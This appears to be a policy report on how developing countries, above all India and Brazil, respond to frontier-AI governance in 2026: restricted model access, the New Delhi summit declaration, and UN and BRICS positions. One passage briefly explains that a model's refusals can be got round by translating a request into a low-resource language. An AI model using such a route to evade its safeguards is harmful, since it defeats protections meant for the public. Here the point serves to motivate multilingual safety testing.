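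A company made one of these decisions and a national government made the other, with no frontier-safety treaty in place. That weakens the claim that international safety rules would create gatekeeping, since gatekeeping began without them. Such rules could entrench it, or they could require companies and host states to share access and warnings more widely.

### Who defines the danger

Another objection is that the companies that build frontier AI, and the states that host them, decide what counts as dangerous, where the thresholds lie and who may test the models. These companies and states have a stake in those decisions. People elsewhere will bear some of the consequences without having had a say, so they have reason to distrust both the account of the risks and the proposed response.

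In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026), the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha writes that many Southern countries enter the frontier era "as users or markets, not as co-designers of risk". He adds that they receive systems that reflect other people's judgements about acceptable risk, with less warning and less time to prepare. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that most of Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia is largely excluded from both AI development and governance.

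The events of 2026 fit this description well. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners and explained that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, the payment system of a country of ten million would rank low, even if its failure would stop the country's whole economy. The June directive was even more opaque. Anthropic complained that the process was not transparent or fair, and says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. If even the developer did not know the reasons, foreign governments that relied on the model had little hope of contesting them.

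One reply is that a biased source can still be right. A model that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous no matter who sets the threshold, and a government that ignores the warning because it came from a company may hurt only its own citizens. This is a good answer to the claim that the risk is invented, but it does not address the complaint about authority, because people who give an accurate warning can still propose a remedy that serves their own interests.

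A better reply is for Southern scholars and governments to help define the dangers, as Abungu and colleagues set out to do. Their list begins with economic decline, ends with mass death from uncontrolled AI, and includes armed conflict, authoritarian rule, manipulation and the subordination of local cultures. Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, a co-author of the Brookings article, both helped write *Voice and Access in AI*. The same people can evidently believe that the South has too little say over frontier risk and that it should take the risk seriously.

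### Whether the risk is remote

The last claim is that where few people use AI, it can do little damage and the greater danger is being left behind, so money should go to access. AI Now describes a prevailing feeling in many Southern countries that those who fail to become active users and innovators will be pushed further to the margins. Wiaterek and colleagues note that the declaration from a 2025 summit of African states in Kigali gave more attention to AI's promise than to systemic risk. Language is a large part of the access problem. Adegoke (2026), in *AI’s uncertain opportunity for Africa*, reports that African policymakers and technology leaders now worry that large language models leave out the continent's languages.

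The objection rests on a weak assumption, that AI can harm a country only if it is used there. Abungu and colleagues describe several ways that AI used elsewhere could hurt a country with little AI of its own. Companies in rich countries could automate the call-centre and IT work they now send abroad, which would reduce export income. Foreign powers could supply AI-enabled weapons to one side of a civil war, as outside states have reportedly done with drones in Sudan. Abungu and colleagues use this second case to answer sceptics who think armed groups in poor countries lack the computing power and knowledge to build such weapons.

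The paper is limited as evidence, partly because it relies on forecasts made in 2024 about systems expected five to ten years later. Economic decline and cultural subordination are serious harms, but they are not catastrophic risks in the sense used by the frontier-risk agenda, which is closer to the paper's chapters on armed conflict and mass death. A minister could accept most of the paper and still think that biological weapons and loss of control are for other countries to deal with.

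Cyberattack is the best test of whether they are, because the evidence is recent. In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the IMF judged that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers look for weak defences and these countries have fewer resources to strengthen theirs. It added that restricting powerful models would give only temporary protection. In 2024 the IMF had reported that cybersecurity policies in these economies often remained insufficient. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported the IMF's finding that only about half the countries surveyed had a cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector or dedicated rules.

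Indian officials acted as though the threat was near. The central bank preliminarily assessed that Mythos could speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, according to Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reports that the government then began testing some of its most sensitive financial and public software. State-owned banks raised their IT spending, according to the OECD's *Indian Banks Boost Cybersecurity Amid Threats from Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

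Countries with weak defences are less exposed if they have few services online, so the greatest danger probably lies in places such as India, Kenya and Costa Rica, which have moved payments or public services online faster than they have secured them. Figures on actual losses are poor. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. These numbers are inconsistent, because $4.12 billion is well under 1% of the continent's output, which was more than $2 trillion.

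Pandemics are harder to judge. Low AI adoption would not protect a country from a pathogen made with AI's help, because the pathogen would cross borders anyway. Abungu and colleagues describe how a future model might lead an untrained person through designing and testing a biological weapon, but they don't measure how much worse poor countries would fare. Weak hospitals and late vaccine deliveries would raise the death toll. Young populations helped some of these countries against COVID-19, which killed mainly older people, but an engineered disease might not follow that pattern.

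### A finance ministry's choice

Suppose the finance ministry of a lower-middle-income country has $5 million a year for AI. It could set up a unit to test models, or it could subsidise computing power for local companies and universities. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, a year's budget would buy 125 advanced chips, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. That is enough to adapt open-weight models to local languages, as Sunflower's developer did, but far too little to train a frontier model.

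If the ministry worries that a testing team would take resources from computing, it should ask what the team would do that nobody else does. By Anthropic's account, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A small team repeating that work would add almost nothing, so the computing subsidy would be the better use of the money. Testing would be the better use if the team checked whether a model gives correct tax advice in the country's own languages, or whether a fraudster can trick an AI agent into approving a payment, because foreign institutes are unlikely to do either. If a donor offers funds for safety work alone, the team takes no money from computing.

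The fear of a frozen lead supports spending on computing, but only on local machines that run open-weight models. These would keep working after another order like that of 12 June, whereas a subsidy spent on subscriptions to closed American models would leave the country exposed to one. The same fear is not a reason to oppose the testing unit, which imposes no rules on anyone. Open-weight models may even increase the need for such a unit, because no provider monitors how people use them.

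Anyone who objects to outsiders defining the danger has reason to prefer the testing unit, because a government without testers must accept or reject other people's thresholds without being able to check them. However, one small team would struggle to get access to a restricted model, which is a reason to share a unit with neighbouring states. Nugraha proposes a similar common early-warning system for risks to banking, energy and telecommunications.

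Again, believing that the risk is remote is a reason to favour computing, and a health or education ministry might reasonably act on that belief. A finance ministry is badly placed to do so, because it is responsible for payments and often for state-owned banks. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told governments that "patching costs money" and that they should leave room for it in their budgets, The Next Web reports. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, asked the country's banks to prepare a coordinated response to threats linked to Mythos, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

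Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that governments would do better to improve governance and the conditions for businesses to use the technology.

On this evidence, the ministry should first pay for a small team to test the state's own financial software and the AI tools it plans to buy. It should work with neighbouring states on anything that needs access to frontier models, and spend the rest of its budget on computing for local developers. A poorer state with few online services could reasonably put computing first.

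### Which claims survive

The objection about who defines the danger is the hardest to rebut. In 2026 a company and a government decided who could use the most capable models, and the replies to the objection show only that the danger may be real regardless of who defines it.

The concern that restrictions would lock in the current AI leaders' advantage still holds in a narrower form. Restrictions can prevent developing countries from getting defensive tools, and limits on open weights would hurt developers who cannot train their own models. Whether international rules would make this worse depends on terms that governments have not yet negotiated, especially those on access and open weights.

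No one has proved that spending on catastrophic risk has taken money from development. Settling the question would require comparing donor and ministry budgets before and after 2023 and finding out what the safety money would otherwise have paid for.

The claim that the risk is remote is wrong about cyberattacks in countries that already run their payments and public services online. Low AI adoption gives a country little protection from engineered pandemics or loss of control, so the dispute over those risks is about how likely such events are anywhere. Experts in the countries that build the models have not settled that question either.

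## India and the New Delhi AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host one of the AI summits. It had signed the main texts at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and as host it chose the use of AI for development as the subject. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that covers affordable access, skills and trust but does not contain the word "safety". Researchers and visiting ministers discussed frontier risk mostly in side sessions.

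### India's position before the summit

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and information technology, represented India at the Bletchley summit. He argued that governments had been too slow to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. His case for acting early drew on harms already familiar from the internet, such as misinformation.

Two years later, Indian officials worried more about restrictions. Sibi George, a senior official in the foreign ministry, set out the government's view to the UN Security Council in September 2025 (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). He recalled that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had asked the Paris summit for rules that address risks, build trust and bring AI's benefits to developing countries. George accepted that AI carries risks, but he warned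 against the "stigmatisation of technologies" and said that nobody should restrict access to technology for development.

India has a particular reason to fear such restrictions. After its nuclear test in 1974, supplier states formed a group to control nuclear exports, and India had trouble buying nuclear technology until the group granted it an exemption in 2008. Proposals to control frontier models may well remind Indian officials of that experience, although George did not make the comparison.

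He was more open to rules on military AI. He told the Council that India supports collective efforts to regulate how states develop and use it, and has its own framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence. But he wanted arms control questions settled in "inclusive and transparent" forums and pointed to the General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission, where every member state has a seat. India was therefore open to international rules on dangerous AI, but cared about who writes them and whether they block civilian use.

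The government also announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Two weeks before the summit, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, backed model testing and danger thresholds in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*. A reader of that foreword alone would have expected the New Delhi text to mention both.

### Why the government chose "impact"

Britain called its meeting a safety summit and France called its own an action summit. George told the Security Council that India's AI Impact Summit would showcase AI's role in "inclusive and sustainable development". Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) explain the aim more fully in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. They write that earlier hosts mainly asked how to build and govern frontier models safely, while India wanted to ask how countries could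 put existing AI to work for people technology has served badly.

Countries without a frontier developer can help answer that question. Singh and colleagues cite Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts have adopted and African courts are now trying out. It needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. On frontier safety, most developing countries can only comment on other people's models.

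The "impact" framing also suited India commercially. The summit brought announcements of more than $200 billion in investment, including $110 billion over seven years from the conglomerate Reliance and $100 billion by 2035 from its rival Adani. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion within two years. That is hard to reconcile with the two largest pledges, which have much longer schedules.

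The government also wanted a large turnout. S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry's top civil servant, described opening the summit to the public as a deliberate effort to democratise it, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, while Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000, compared with about a hundred people at Bletchley. Brookings judged the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

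By then, other governments had also begun to move away from the word "safety". At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Singh and colleagues note that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days later, and that the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025. India's change of vocabulary therefore followed a change in the countries that had originally promoted the frontier-risk agenda.

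### The three themes and seven working areas

The organisers grouped the summit's work under three "sutras", or themes: people, planet and progress. According to Singh and colleagues, "people" covered skills, jobs and the inclusion of neglected languages and communities, "planet" covered AI's demand for energy and other resources, and "progress" covered wider access to computing power, data and open-source models.

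Seven "chakras", or working areas, came below these, each with its own working group. The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in full, has a section on each area, and every section mentions at least one voluntary product.

| Working area | What the endorsers recognised | Voluntary product |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Countries need affordable connectivity and AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
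| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of working examples |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security matters, and policy should leave room for innovation | Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Shared infrastructure would help researchers use AI | International network of AI-for-science institutions |
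| Access for social empowerment | Collaboration can help people reach services and information | Platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human capital | People need AI skills, training and literacy | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI systems should use less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

Some of these products could be useful. The Impact Commons, for example, lists the money, staff and technology each project required, so a health ministry can judge whether it could copy a scheme from abroad. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will become outdated without permanent staff and funding, and suggest adding failed projects. None of the seven areas is about frontier AI, and only one deals with any kind of danger.

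### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier". It contains nothing like the Bletchley warning of catastrophe, or the Seoul ministers' examples of severe risks and their plan for danger thresholds. It also does not mention the three earlier summits or the *International AI Safety Report*, although the report's chair presented the new edition in New Delhi that week.

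In the two-paragraph section on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for public trust and economic benefits. They recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also consider it important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects", but don't name any.

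Security and safety overlap but are not the same. Engineers usually use "security" to mean protecting a system from attackers, such as someone who steals a model's weights or tampers with its training data. A model could be secure in that sense and still give a novice useful help with a pathogen. Singh and colleagues interpret the change more generously, as broadening the earlier focus on safety to include AI's security implications. The declaration does not define the term, so an official could defend either reading.

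The vocabulary changed during the preparations. The working group for this area was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. In the declaration, the area became "Secure and Trusted AI", and what appears to be the same store became the "Trusted AI Commons". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, already has the section's final wording, so "safety" had been removed more than a week before the leaders met. The draft does not show whether India, the United States or another government removed it.

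Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. By this measure attention to safety declined gradually, but the bigger change in substance came at Paris. New Delhi's endorsers then dropped some of the remaining topics, including market concentration and information integrity, so critics who care only about present harms also have grounds for complaint.

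### What it adds on affordable access

The declaration is firmer on access than on anything else. The endorsers describe affordable connectivity as a prerequisite for using AI and recognise that cheaper and wider access to AI resources would be critical to letting all countries "develop, adopt and deploy" the technology. The governments at Bletchley had only welcomed policies that could help developing countries build capacity. Access came first in the New Delhi text, and the aim included developing AI as well as buying it.

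However, the declaration provides only weak means of achieving its aims. Its endorsers "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, fewer than a third as many as endorsed the declaration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long. No government promised computing power, money or a date. Nolan observes that the declaration sidesteps the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few economies and companies.

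India also sought access in other ways that week. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure semiconductor supply chains and counter China's AI efforts. It also set a target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, for its public computing programme by the end of 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that countries could achieve "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, and the US government presented new ways to finance its purchase.

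These arrangements may well give India more computing power than the declaration will, but they depend on India's large market and Washington's interest in it as a partner. Nepal and Mozambique also endorsed the declaration, and neither can expect a domestic conglomerate to pledge $110 billion. For countries like them, the declaration was the main thing on offer, so its lack of funding and deadlines is more serious.

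### Who endorsed it

News reports give different numbers of endorsers because governments kept joining. India announced the declaration on Saturday 21 February, two days after the meeting it records. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it by then. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

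Bangladesh joined next, which explains the 89 names in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list adds Colombia and has 92 names, covering 90 countries and the two organisations. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

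The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the declaration, though the United States and Britain had refused to sign at Paris. More than 35 of the 90 endorsers are developing countries, not counting China, the Gulf monarchies, Singapore and the Central Asian states, compared with fifteen at Paris and eight at Bletchley. Twelve are African. Cuba, Fiji and Trinidad and Tobago also endorsed it; no island state from the Caribbean or the Pacific had signed any of the earlier texts.

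Nigeria, which signed at all three earlier summits, and South Africa, which signed at Paris, are not on the list. Neither is Malaysia, though its digital minister spoke at a safety session during the summit. As with Brazil at Seoul, these countries' absence from the list is poor evidence of disagreement.

### The Frontier AI Impact Commitments

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two voluntary commitments for companies. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI.

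In one commitment, the companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and to publish the findings in anonymised, aggregated form. The aim is to help policymakers understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. India's labour ministry would have good reason to want these figures because the country has a large outsourcing industry, but they would be most useful to it if companies broke them down by country and occupation.

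In the other, the companies agreed to do more to test their models in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South. This takes up a concern the Seoul ministers had raised.

Neither commitment is about catastrophic risk, although Nolan's article introduces them as "a pair of safety commitments". A company could keep both promises and still release a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. They are easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul, in which 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

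The commitment on languages might indirectly help with severe risks. A safeguard that works in English can fail in a language with little training data, so someone could get round a refusal by translating the request. A company that tested its model's refusals in Hausa or Santali would find such gaps. But both Singh and colleagues and Nolan describe the commitment as one to make models reliable and useful for more people, and a company could fulfil it without testing refusals.

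### The safety work that took place in New Delhi

Safety received a fair amount of attention outside the official texts. Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report*. The OECD held a panel on the reports that companies publish about their own safety practices, and several civil society groups ran sessions on evaluation. Brookings found that these discussions mostly showed how hard testing has become, because new models score so highly on existing tests that evaluators can learn little about their limits from the results.

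The most relevant session for governments, on international coordination of AI safety, took place on 20 February. The organiser was AI Safety Connect, which brings officials, companies and researchers together twice a year. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a post on an Indian government website, says the session was about how developing economies could act together on safety standards and avoid remaining "rule-takers". Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the speakers' arguments.

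Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, focused on enforcement, arguing that standards and regulations have no practical effect unless a country has an agency that can apply them. Malaysia had used its 2025 chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to set up a regional AI safety network, and he wanted permanent institutions to continue that work after the chairmanship ended.

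Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems that other countries build, but they can turn scientific findings into policy if they pay for testing. She compared this with aviation, where regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after long research and simulation. She also wanted countries to agree on compatible standards, so that companies would not face different costs in each market.

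Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, argued that poorer countries need help before they deploy AI widely, while they can still design protection into their systems. He suggested that they could learn from exercises in which large technology companies attack a system to find its weak points. He and the two ministers wanted more capacity to test and enforce, which costs money and is a kind of access. None of them treated safety as competing with development.

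The panel disagreed on priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown in the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, prioritised shared reporting of AI incidents, which could grow into an international response centre. In Digital Watch's summary, neither minister took up Tallinn's proposal, and no Indian minister is listed among the speakers. The declaration's wording on the subject had been fixed at least ten days earlier, so India gave the safety community a place on the programme but no way to affect the outcome.

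### Did India widen the process or empty it?

Singh and colleagues, who give the most favourable verdict, argue that India proved a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad agreement to them. In their view, development became a legitimate basis for global cooperation on AI and no longer had to wait for governments to settle safety questions. They cite the American and British endorsements as evidence that India balanced opposing views well. Brookings is less favourable about the summit but concludes that safety remained on the agenda as practical work on testing and standards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped that binding agreements would follow.

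Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, saw it differently. He told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. Neither Brakel nor Carnegie India is a neutral party. Brakel's institute campaigns for controls on frontier AI, while Carnegie India works on India's role in technology policy and ran an event alongside the summit.

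India widened participation. The list of endorsers is 50% longer than the one from Paris and includes regions that had never taken part. The claim that India set the terms is harder to accept. Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and his government then endorsed a text that contains no governance measures and would not require the United States or China to change any policy. The agreement was probably so broad because the text required so little of those who endorsed it.

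Frontier risk had already gone from the Paris summit's text a year earlier, which weakens the charge that India stripped the summit process of substance. India co-chaired the Paris summit and may share some responsibility, though its part in the wording is unclear. It can fairly be blamed for missing an opportunity in New Delhi. The minister in charge had just endorsed danger thresholds in print, but the declaration his government presided over mentions neither thresholds nor tests of dangerous abilities.

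The consequences of that omission became clearer within two months, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. Anthropic had signed the New Delhi commitments, but those covered usage data and languages. The declaration did not entitle its endorsers to a warning or to use the model defensively, and India had to negotiate access for itself.

A clause on sharing warnings about dangerous models would therefore have served both India's access agenda and the safety agenda. The negotiators treated frontier risk as a matter for others, and so left out a form of access that developing countries soon needed. The earlier texts would not have provided it either, because the Seoul ministers set up no channel for passing on warnings and the 2024 company commitments did not promise foreign governments early access.

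Governments could endorse the New Delhi text and still act on frontier risk. Finland, Kenya, Norway and Singapore all endorsed it, and their leaders signed the September 2026 Call for control of frontier models. They launched the Call during the UN's high-level week rather than through the summit series, which suggests that they did not want to wait for the next summit. Switzerland will host that summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Singh and colleagues propose that the Swiss use it to explore a shared scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models for countries unable to do so themselves. If governments adopted this proposal, the New Delhi language of trust would come to cover some of the older catastrophic-risk agenda.

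### India at the United Nations in September 2026

India took the same position after the summit. *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* (2026), from India's Permanent Mission to the UN, summarises the country's approach to AI as MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. In the paper, India promises to argue for "primacy of Member States" in AI governance and for making AI resources available to all. The paper's passages on AI do not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk.

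Foreign minister S. Jaishankar spoke about AI at least three times during the General Assembly's high-level week. On 22 September, the day after Finland and Norway launched the Call, he warned that AI must not create new divides, and India urged developing countries to use their existing platforms to press their concerns, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026).

Later that week, Jaishankar spoke more directly about risk. At a session on AI and maritime security that he chaired with his Greek counterpart, he spoke of the need to anticipate AI's consequences and "mitigate its risks". IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) reports that he described cyber operations against ships, communications and undersea infrastructure, and said that autonomous systems at sea leave less time for decisions and make it harder to establish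 who is responsible for an attack. These dangers are serious, and some could escalate into conflict between states. He proposed addressing them through transparency, technical cooperation and existing international law, and did not mention limits on the models themselves.

In his main speech, on 26 September, Jaishankar told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation" to shape its AI ecosystem, with its own models and its own ways of deploying them, in line with national goals. Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) also quotes him as saying that technology meant to give hope had become "a source of anxiety", and that the misuse of AI was sharpening bias and weakening mutual respect. The harms he named were social, much like those Chandrasekhar named at Bletchley.

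Jaishankar did not say what he meant by a right to develop one's own models. Such a right could protect a country from having its access cut off, as happened to every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models in June. It could support a government that wants stricter domestic rules than its neighbours have. It could also serve as an argument against any international body with the power to stop a model, which might conflict with the Call's proposal for a new institution.

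India was not among the 22 leaders who signed the Call at its launch. In the remarks reported by Webindia123 and IANS, Jaishankar neither supported nor criticised it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that India did sign another text that week, the Partners for Multilateralism declaration, alongside Brazil, Kenya, Barbados, Canada, Australia and the EU. However, that declaration concerns multilateralism and UN reform rather than AI specifically, so India's signature is not evidence that it has moved towards frontier controls.

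India prefers to work through the UN, where it can speak for a large group of states and no small group decides the rules. It would probably be more willing to support an institution to oversee frontier models if all UN members had a say in running it and received computing power, models and early warnings in return.

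## Brazil: concentration of power, the United Nations and BRICS

Brazil, like India, wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Indian officials worry most about losing access to the technology, while Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, worries most that a few companies in a few countries will own and control it. Brazil also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe, and a bill in its Congress would place duties on the developers of powerful general-purpose models. This makes its absence from the September 2026 Call hard to interpret.

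### Lula's speeches

When Lula opened the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked the foreign-owned social network X for defying court orders. According to the official transcript, *Speech by President Lula* (2024), he argued that a sovereign state must be able to enforce its laws online against digital platforms that consider themselves above the law. He went from this dispute over who makes the rules in Brazil to AI, which he described as turning into an oligopoly of knowledge, and asked for an intergovernmental system in which every state has a seat.

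A year later, in *Discurso do presidente Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva na abertura do Debate* (2025), he called for multilateral governance to mitigate the risks of AI, in line with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. By then he had another reason to avoid dealing with Washington alone, because in July 2025 the United States had opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its digital rules and Pix, its public instant-payment system.

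Tech Policy Press quotes Lula as saying at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that a handful of conglomerates take the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value or income. When few control the algorithms and infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". On this view, foreign developers train models partly on the data of a country's people and then sell the results back to it, while the profits and most of the skilled jobs stay abroad.

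The other harms he named in New Delhi were mostly social. ANBA, the Brazil-Arab News Agency, reports that he mentioned hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide. LatestLY, an Indian news site, adds autonomous weapons and the exploitation of workers. Only autonomous weapons come close to catastrophic risk, and the concern there is what armies choose to deploy, not what a commercial model might do outside its developer's control.

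Lula also told the summit that work in other forums, including the G7, could not replace "the universality of the United Nations". Brazil has reason to prefer the UN, where it has a vote in the General Assembly, because it is at best a guest at the G7 and has long experience of winning other countries' support. But a large membership does not guarantee the result Brazil wants. The New Delhi declaration, which 90 countries endorsed, left out the Paris statement's aim of avoiding market concentration. Tech Policy Press concluded that the summit had sidelined Brazil's vision.

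By September 2026 Lula was openly angry with the UN itself. He told the General Assembly that its credibility "has never been so low" (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026, *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly*). He blamed the Security Council and, in the Portuguese text, recalled that Brazil had warned about the consequences of the veto as early as 1946 (Terra, 2026, *Confira o discurso de Lula na ONU na íntegra*). He evidently wants AI to be overseen by the part of the UN where all members have an equal vote.

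The United Nations, Lula's preferred forum, is fair but has little power to enforce AI rules on the United States and China, which hold vetoes in the Security Council and host nearly all the frontier developers. They could ignore a General Assembly resolution on AI, because such resolutions do not bind states, and no treaty could restrain their companies unless the two states joined it.

In the same speech, Lula attacked "techno-oligarchs" who want neoliberalism without rules, according to Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026). Donald Trump spoke after him, and Pizarro's *Lula x Trump* (2026) lists AI regulation among the subjects on which the two presidents disagreed. She also points out that both were in the middle of election campaigns, so each was speaking partly to voters at home.

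### From the G20 to the BRICS statement

Brazil chaired the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, its government pushed digital inclusion and AI governance there. At the leaders' meeting in Rio de Janeiro that November, Lula called for governance that would make the most of AI's opportunities and mitigate its risks. The leaders' declaration treated AI largely as a matter of development, work and rights. The G20 works by consensus, so Brazil probably had little chance of getting the declaration to directly criticize the concentration of an industry based mainly in the United States.

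In July 2025, Brazil had a friendlier audience at the BRICS summit, also held in Rio. BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance alongside their *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), which covers all the group's work. MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) reports that AI governance had never before been a significant item on the group's agenda.

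The leaders put development first, calling AI "a milestone opportunity to boost development", as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). In *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, written for the Brazilian presidency's website, D'Auria gives the aim of the AI statement as fair and inclusive access for all countries, whatever their level of development. Lula also warned at the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires".

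The leaders also wanted a global framework rooted in sovereignty, with the UN at its core, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. The group could easily agree on sovereignty because each member can interpret it differently. To Brazil it means that its courts can give orders to a foreign platform, while to Iran or Russia it can also mean that no outsider may object to how the state censors its own internet.

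The BRICS position on open models conflicts with part of the frontier-risk agenda. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the group called for open-source development and for sharing technology and knowledge worldwide. A government worried about concentration of power will favour open models because they are the most direct answer to Lula's complaint: a Brazilian university can run and adapt one without asking an American company. But a release cannot be undone, so a government worried mainly about misuse will tend to favour restriction.

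The leaders were much vaguer about danger. In the declaration's sentence on the subject, they call for global governance that would "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries. The sentence does not single out catastrophe or specify what to test or when a developer should stop. A government worried about engineered pandemics could sign it, and so could one worried only about biased lending. Bletchley's warning and the Seoul ministers' examples were far more definite.

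China's signature is awkward for Brazil's argument because the group that called for wider sharing includes one of the two countries where frontier development is concentrated. Open release also suits Chinese companies, which already supply many developers abroad. China also had its own plans for the group. A photograph taken several weeks before the summit shows the logo of a China-BRICS AI cooperation centre in Shanghai (Sun, 2025, *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN). More use of Chinese models would weaken American companies' hold on the market, but it could leave Brazil dependent on suppliers from two foreign countries instead of mainly one.

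D'Auria reports that three partner countries, Bolivia, Cuba and Malaysia, also endorsed the AI statement. In September 2025 Lula counted AI governance among the important decisions taken in Rio, in *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS* (2025). The word "decisions" overstates what The Guardian Nigeria describes as a set of guidelines.

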